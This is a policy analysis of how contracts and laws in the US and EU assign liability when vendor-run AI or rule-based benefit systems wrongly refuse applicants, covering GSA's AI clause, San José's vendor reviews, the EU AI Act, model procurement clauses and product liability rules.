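The June draft received more than 75 comments, many about products that combine several companies' work. One company may train a model, another host it, a third adapt it to the agency's files, and a fourth sell the finished product. In its drafts, GSA tried to give the agency one company to hold responsible. The March version made the main contractor responsible for the other companies' compliance.

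Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that holding a platform provider to the clause for models it does not control rests on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir cannot retrain another company's model and may not know when the developer changes it.

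But a platform provider decides which models to offer, what instructions and documents they receive, and what checks an answer must pass before it reaches a case file. It can also test a model on the agency's old cases before offering it, without understanding how the model works inside. Indiana's courts held IBM responsible for a project in which ACS did the largest share of the work, and a main contractor normally accepts that risk and charges for it. Palantir's argument is much stronger when the agency picks the model itself from a list and overrides the provider's advice.

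A building contractor can make its electrician accept the client's terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that the large AI companies, by contrast, sell on standard terms they will not change and do not sign assurances for individual contracts. A small firm that adapts their models for an agency would then owe the government for faults and be unable to recover the money from anyone. It would have to raise its price or stop bidding.

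The coalition proposed two remedies, the first much better than the second. The first was for GSA to negotiate government terms with the main model companies and publish a list of those that accept. GSA is well placed to do this because it has already negotiated prices with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the smaller firms would then be responsible only for how they set up the model. The second was a safe harbour that would free a contractor from liability whenever it broke the clause because a model company refused to cooperate. The government would then have no remedy in those cases, and contractors would have little reason to choose a cooperative model company.

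Nvidia argued that the June draft would cause agencies to lose access to open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, and its publisher may never learn that an agency is using it. The draft would have passed duties down to the model's developer, who has no relationship with the government and could not meet them. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," the company wrote. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, also called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

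Nvidia has an interest in the answer because it sells the chips that run open models, but the argument is sound on data protection, since a publisher that never receives government data can't leak it. Open models also make it easier to leave a vendor, because an agency can keep running the same model on another company's computers. The NHS, by contrast, would lose Foundry if it left Palantir.

The weakness of Nvidia's principle is that a model can harm people without any data being lost or leaked. If the publisher of an open model has no duties, the company that uses it to process people's claims has to answer for the model's mistakes. Palantir argues that such a company should not be responsible for them. If GSA had accepted both arguments in full, nobody outside the agency would have been responsible for a bad open model.

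GSA mostly sided with Nvidia. In the final text, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. The rules on foreign control also do not pass down to models whose weights, code and training data are all public, but this exemption does not cover models with only public weights. It is unclear how the foreign control rules would apply to the publisher of such a model if it handles no government data and so does not count as a subcontractor.

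Palantir got less. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it now has to use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors instead of the due diligence in the June draft. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the contractor must report material violations within 72 hours. This seems a fair division of duties over data, but it leaves the agency in a weak position on accuracy, because a vendor can make reasonable efforts, document them, and still supply a model that is wrong too often for the job.

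### The case for holding the agency responsible

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, puts the responsibility on the agencies that buy AI. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies need clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability for AI, whether they or their vendors run it. One of Sill's examples is a system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious, which delays help while staff review the case.

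Holding the agency responsible is the right rule for applicants who are refused. They deal with the agency and can't be expected to find out which of four companies caused a mistake. The agency also makes the decisions that turn an error into a loss, such as whether to stop payments before a review. The rule gives people one obvious defendant, as Robodebt's victims had.

On its own, though, the rule would make taxpayers pay the whole cost, and a vendor that expects the agency to pay has less reason to test its product. The rule also depends on courts being willing to award money, which the court in Missouri's food assistance case did not do. Sill's argument and GSA's clause are compatible if the agency compensates the public and can then recover much of the cost from the vendor, but GSA's clause does not provide for that recovery.

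### What states and cities ask of vendors

Federal rules on buying AI do not cover state benefits, so the terms that matter most to applicants are the ones states and cities write themselves. San José, California, reviews AI products before it buys them and looks more closely at those that could do more harm. The vendor must fill in a fact sheet that describes the model, its training data, its measured performance and the conditions in which it works badly. The city also publishes a register of the systems it has reviewed.

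San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that other public bodies could use the same documents. Its templates include the vendor fact sheet and a standard agreement with AI terms. A small county that cannot draft such terms itself can copy them, and a vendor can complete the fact sheet once and send it to many buyers.

The vendor fills in the fact sheet, so the agency still has to repeat the vendor's tests on its own records. A small county may not have the staff to do this, which is a good reason for coalition members to share test results as well as forms.

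Kim and Kesari, who found few fairness terms in state contracts, want every state to adopt similar practices. Their article for the Federation of American Scientists proposes standard AI clauses based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. It also proposes reviews that become stricter as the risk rises, modelled on San José and Colorado, and fact sheets that vendors must supply to win or renew a contract. They argue that contract terms are easier to get than new laws, which seems right, since an agency can change its own template without a vote.

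A condition on renewal works only if renewals come up often and the agency is able to refuse. Contracts run seven years on average, so a faulty system could operate for years before the vendor had to produce a new fact sheet. A two-year term, with renewal only if the system passes the agency's own test, would make the agency review it sooner. Vendors would probably charge more for the shorter commitment, and an agency with no replacement ready would be tempted to renew regardless of the result, as British ministers did with Palantir.

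Shared purchasing could spread good contract terms as quickly as bad ones. Kim and Kesari warn that joint agreements lock many governments into the same conditions. The latest NASPO ValuePoint agreements run until 2036, so a state that wants new AI clauses before then will have to add them through its own addendum, as Iowa did to add its general terms.

Agencies that want a method instead of a form can use IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI from the engineers' association IEEE. It sets out steps for defining the problem, writing the tender, evaluating the products, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. Its scope is wider than OMB's because it also covers automated decision systems. The standard is voluntary and binds a vendor only if an agency writes it into a contract.

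Texas has gone further than most by legislating. Senate Bill 1964, which took effect in September 2025, covers AI that is a controlling factor in decisions such as whether someone gets a government service. The agency or its vendor must assess the system's risks and limitations and give the assessment to the state's technology department on request. If a vendor breaks the law and does not fix the violation after formal notices, the agency can cancel the contract without further obligation.

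That is a real penalty, but an agency that depends on the vendor to pay weekly benefits will hesitate to use it. The law probably does not cover software that only follows fixed rules, so it would exclude the Deloitte eligibility system that Texas staff were correcting by hand with 45 workarounds.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

There is very little evidence that these terms change results. GSA's clause has been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and the government is not publicly known to have used it to suspend a model or recover removal costs. No published study appears to compare wrongful decisions before and after an agency adopted San José's review, the GovAI fact sheet or the IEEE standard. Kim and Kesari's figures measure what contracts contain, not whether officials use those terms.

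Under earlier contracts, officials enforced terms they could check against a number, such as the deadlines that Virtix and IBM missed. Duties to use best efforts, exercise due diligence or prioritise accuracy have no such number, so a vendor can dispute whether it broke them.

An agency that buys a language model through GSA could add the missing error limit to its order. For example, the order could allow the model to wrongly recommend refusal in no more than 1% of eligible cases, measured every quarter on a random sample that skilled staff decide without seeing the model's answer. With a sample of 2,000 eligible cases, the limit would be 20 wrong recommendations. The clause already allows the government to run such a test and suspend the model if it fails, but the agency would have to add a term requiring the vendor to pay when the model gets people's cases wrong.

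## European Union rules: the AI Act, model contract clauses and product liability

In the European Union, a company that sells AI for deciding who gets a benefit will have legal duties even if its contract doesn't mention them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some duties on the vendor and others on the agency, whereas the American purchasing rules bind vendors only through their contracts. The main duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, but kept the original August 2030 deadline for public authorities to make older systems comply.

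The AI Act does not give people a right to compensation when a system wrongly refuses them a benefit. They have to rely on other laws, most of which do not apply to the vendor.

### Which benefit systems are high-risk

The Act's strictest duties apply to the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex. These include AI that authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use for judging whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, or for granting, cutting, stopping or reclaiming those benefits. A contractor that ran a welfare office with its own AI would therefore be covered, while the American clause for language models apparently leaves out AI that a contractor uses internally.

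The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of high-risk and exempt systems. A system that flags sickness benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if a person investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend the payment. A chatbot that advises a caseworker on how the law applies to a particular applicant is also high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt, and so is a tool that summarises medical reports, as long as the caseworker has to review the relevant information before deciding.

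The exemption for summaries looks too generous. A summary that leaves out one diagnosis could lead to someone losing a disability benefit, and a caseworker with a full queue may not open the original report. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to assess things such as their behaviour or finances. Rotterdam's fraud model did this, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that many eligibility systems do too.

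The larger gap in the Act is software that follows fixed rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 and Michigan's logic trees would almost certainly be exempt. The line is blurred, though, because the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI technologies. A large eligibility system built from thousands of legal rules might be classified either way, and the vendor decides first.

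### What the vendor and the agency each have to do

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In an outsourced benefit system, the vendor is normally the provider and the agency is normally the deployer.

| | Vendor (provider) | Agency (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Writes technical documentation and instructions for use | Follows the instructions |
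| Accuracy | Achieves an "appropriate" level and declares it in the instructions | Monitors the system and reports serious incidents |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained staff with the authority to do so |
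| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None, though the agency may reuse the vendor's earlier work | Completes it before first use |
| Registration in an EU database | Registers the system | Registers its use of the system |
| Explanation | Supplies information for interpreting the output | Tells people that it uses the system and explains decisions on request |

An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties. A city that retrains its fraud-detection model every year, as Rotterdam did, would need to check whether it had become the system's provider.

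In the impact assessment, an agency has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it might do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Under this rule, Michigan's agency would have had to consider, before switching on MiDAS, what would happen to someone who had moved and never received the questionnaire. An agency must notify a national regulator of the result and put a summary in the database. It doesn't have to estimate what errors would cost or set money aside for them.

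The right to an explanation is the Act's most useful provision for individuals. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the agency what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. People in Arkansas who lost home care needed this information and could not get it from their notices. But the explanation has to come from the agency, which can only pass on what it knows. Instructions that help staff interpret a score may not explain why it was 0.7 instead of 0.4.

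The Act does less to ensure that systems are checked. Vendors of benefit systems assess their own compliance, since the amendment confirms that only biometric systems, among the uses listed in the annex, go to outside assessors. The Act sets no maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, given that MiDAS searched claims going back six years, although other laws may require agencies to keep records for longer.

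A vendor that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its own agencies can be fined. People harmed by the system don't receive this money, though they can complain to the regulator.

### A later start, and a 2030 deadline for older public systems

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that vendors need to show compliance were late, and because governments were late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise vendors. Both problems were real, but the new date still depends on governments and standards bodies finishing work they have already failed to finish on time.

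High-risk systems already on the market on December 2, 2027 stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment applies this grace period to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a vendor sells a fraud detector to one city in November 2027 and the same product, unchanged, to 20 more over the next two years, none of the 21 copies has to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030.

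An agency that signs a seven-year contract in December 2026 could therefore use a system for more than three and a half years before the duties apply. It has good reason to ask for the same protections in its contract, because the vendor will have to provide them by 2030 anyway.

The EU has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality in a way that leads to unjustified treatment. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that lawmakers did not postpone the provisions on registration and explanation, which formally took effect on August 2, 2026. These provisions may do little before the end of 2027, because both refer to high-risk systems and lawmakers postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An agency would probably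 argue that no benefit system is legally high-risk yet.

Until then, the EU's general data protection law is more useful. It restricts decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects, and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. People can also claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by violations. The agency is the usual defendant, but a vendor that processes data for it can be liable if it broke its own duties under that law or ignored the agency's lawful instructions. A wrong refusal doesn't automatically violate data protection law, so a claimant must also show a violation such as inaccurate records or unlawful use of nationality. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax administration under data protection law in the childcare benefits affair.

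### Model clauses for the contract

Agencies can get more from a contract than from the AI Act. They can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) as a schedule to their main agreement with a supplier.

Its audit terms are strong. The agency can audit the supplier once a calendar year, and again after any substantial modification, using its own staff or an independent auditor. The supplier must open its premises, make staff available for interviews and provide any information the agency requests. The agency may publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix a defect by the deadline in the audit report, it is automatically in default. The agency pays for the auditor and normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, but owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that it breached its obligations. Michigan's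 right to inspect its vendor's privacy and security programme was much narrower.

The clauses require the supplier to test the system against preset thresholds before delivery, and to do so in the agency's own environment if asked. Testing there would help an agency whose claims contain much less fraud than the vendor's sample.

The supplier keeps the logs it controls for the whole contract and hands them over at the end, which is far better than the Act's six months. On request, it must also hand over the agency's data in a common file format that the agency chooses. The same applies to the supplier's own training data, unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex. The supplier can't charge extra for any of this unless the contract allows it. States that hire Deloitte, by contrast, often pay for change orders.

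The clauses do not generally require the supplier to transfer the software or let another company run it, so an agency that left would not automatically get the model. It would have its data, logs and documentation, and could pay someone to build a replacement from them. Two terms that would make this easier are optional: the right to have a third party develop the system further with the supplier's data, and a duty to provide what the agency needs to manage the system's risks after the contract ends.

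The duty to help explain decisions is the best-drafted part, but unfortunately it is also optional. An agency that includes the full version can obtain the source code, the training data and the reasons for choosing the model, and can share them with the person affected as far as needed to explain the decision. With that clause, Idaho could have pointed out that the publisher of its assessment manual had already agreed to disclosure.

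### What the clauses leave blank

The annex on accuracy consists of one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." An agency that writes "95%" will have the same trouble as the buyer of the fraud detector that wrongly flagged 4,950 honest people. An agency that leaves it blank will have little to hold the supplier to in an audit. The drafters could have listed the rates a buyer needs to state, though they could hardly have chosen one figure for every kind of system.

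The model clauses do not include one on liability. They require the supplier to cover third parties' claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", including claims by regulators. The supplier might therefore have to pay a privacy regulator's fine, but probably not a family's claim for five months of missing benefits. The introduction to the first version, published by the European Commission (2023), listed liability among the subjects left to the main agreement, along with payment and acceptance. That is reasonable for a schedule that has to work in 27 legal systems, but an agency can adopt every clause and still have a liability cap far below the harm the system could do.

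In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses really minor and finds that the accompanying commentary gives little help with fitting them into a full contract. This matters most for small agencies. A ministry with its own lawyers can fill in the annexes and reconcile them with the main agreement, but a small town probably can't.

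### Who uses them

Public bodies don't have to use the clauses, and the document carries a disclaimer that it isn't an official position of the Commission. The clauses began in Amsterdam, where from late 2019 the city worked with lawyers, buyers, suppliers and developers on standard terms for purchasing algorithms, according to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. The city's slides by Prinsen and Naves (2023), in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, list the three things it wanted from suppliers. These were, roughly, technical transparency about how the software works, procedural transparency about how the supplier built it, and explainability, meaning why it produced a particular result.

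Other Dutch buyers seem to have started using the terms early. Drafts, including the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, are attached to at least two tenders on the national procurement site. The drafts define an algorithmic application as software that automatically makes predictions, decisions or recommendations using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. This definition is broader than the AI Act's and could well include a program like MiDAS, which compared wage records with benefit payments.

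The legal expert Jeroen Naves then worked with two Commission departments to turn Amsterdam's terms into the EU version, according to Living-in.EU's *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion*. The EU version kept some of the breadth of Amsterdam's terms by letting a buyer list in its annex an algorithmic system that isn't AI under the Act. An agency buying rule-based benefit software can therefore use the contract to get protections that the Act doesn't provide for such software.

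There seems to be no public count of the contracts that use the EU clauses, and no published audit carried out under them. Their effect on wrongful refusals is unknown.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published similar model clauses in March 2025, also aimed at audit and handover. Agencies don't have to use these either (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025, *New model clauses for AI*). One part covers AI systems built to order, and the other covers services in which the seller may use AI itself. The second part matters for outsourcing because an agency that buys decisions instead of software may not know that a model is making them. The Australian Government Solicitor, which helped draft the clauses, also recommends them for rule-based decision tools (*Legal update no. 327*). Robodebt was such a tool, but the government ran it, so there would have been no supplier to audit.

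### Product liability covers injuries, not lost benefits

The EU has also rewritten the rules that let people sue the maker of a defective product without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out the new rules, and national laws put them into effect. They cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

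The directive would help someone suing a software vendor in three ways. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules. A claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also eases the burden of proof. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose the evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

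A vendor can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so the liability cap it negotiated with the agency would not apply. Its liability to that person also isn't reduced when someone else, such as the agency, contributed to the harm. Michigan's vendors therefore could not have reduced a claim of this kind by blaming the agency, though they could still have argued that their product was not defective.

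The directive is of little use to most people wrongly refused a benefit, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data. Its preamble lists harms that do not trigger liability by themselves, including pure economic loss (lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damaged property), discrimination and breaches of privacy.

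Three invented cases show the effect. In each, a vendor's faulty software causes the refusal.

- A woman goes without €900 a month for five months and pays €600 in interest on a loan to cover her rent. She has lost €5,100 at first, and €600 even after the agency pays the arrears. She can't claim either sum from the vendor under the directive.
- A man loses his home care, falls while trying to wash alone and breaks his hip. He may claim for his treatment and lost earnings, and for pain if national law allows it.
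- A father receives a false demand for €20,000 and develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses. He may claim for the therapy and for wages he lost through illness. He can't claim the €20,000, because the demand caused the illness and not the other way round.

Even the second and third cases would be hard to win. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a vendor would argue that nobody expects safety from benefits software. That argument is much stronger for a program that calculates payments than for one that sets a disabled man's hours of care.

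There is a case for excluding purely financial losses. One coding error can cost hundreds of thousands of people money, and a company liable without fault for all of it might be impossible to insure. Financial losses are also easier to reverse than physical injuries, because an agency can repay a benefit. But repayment doesn't cover evictions and loan interest, and an agency that still trusts its software's results won't repay anything. Benefit systems mostly do financial harm, so the new rules miss nearly all of the losses in the Michigan and Robodebt cases and cover only the physical and psychological harm that sometimes followed.

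### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have filled part of this gap by making it easier to sue under national fault laws over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies and users to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Countries would have kept their own rules on which losses count, so the proposal could have covered a refused benefit in a country that compensates financial loss.

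IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". That April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament, "We need to fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules" (Euronews, 2025). She also preferred regulations, which apply identically across the EU, to directives, which each country writes into its own law. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July, after some countries and members of parliament had failed to change its mind.

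Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the AI Liability Directive through parliament, called the plan to drop it a "strategic mistake" (Kroet 2025, Euronews). ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* also reports his warning that, without common rules, each country would handle AI liability claims differently. Some observers suspected American pressure, because the announcement came just after Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), this may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble.

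Virkkunen's argument for seeing the AI Act working first is weaker now that the EU has delayed the Act's main duties for benefit systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Evidence of how those duties work will come more than five years after the liability proposal at the earliest. But benefit claimants lost less than Voss's words suggest, because the proposal did not make anyone liable without fault. A vendor that had faithfully coded an agency's unlawful rule could still have argued that it had broken no duty.

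### Suing the state instead

That leaves the agency as the most realistic defendant, under national rules that vary widely. In Germany, the state is liable when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the applicant. It can be liable for purely financial loss, but not if the applicant carelessly failed to use an available appeal. In the Netherlands, the state usually has to compensate people for damage caused by a decision that a court has annulled. A decision that nobody challenged in time normally counts as lawful, even if it was wrong. This would have been a serious obstacle for parents in the childcare benefits scandal who had never appealed. Most of them were better off with the special compensation scheme than under ordinary law.

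Under EU law, a member state must also compensate people for a sufficiently serious breach of an EU rule that gives them rights, if the breach directly caused their loss. Once the AI Act's duties apply, someone might argue that an agency's failure to explain its decision deprived them of the chance to appeal in time. They would have to prove that the appeal would have succeeded, or at least that it had a real chance.

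Applicants in these countries can therefore sometimes get compensation that the product rules exclude, but taxpayers pay it. Whether the agency can recover the money from the vendor depends on the liability terms in the main contract, which the Commission's clauses leave each agency to negotiate.
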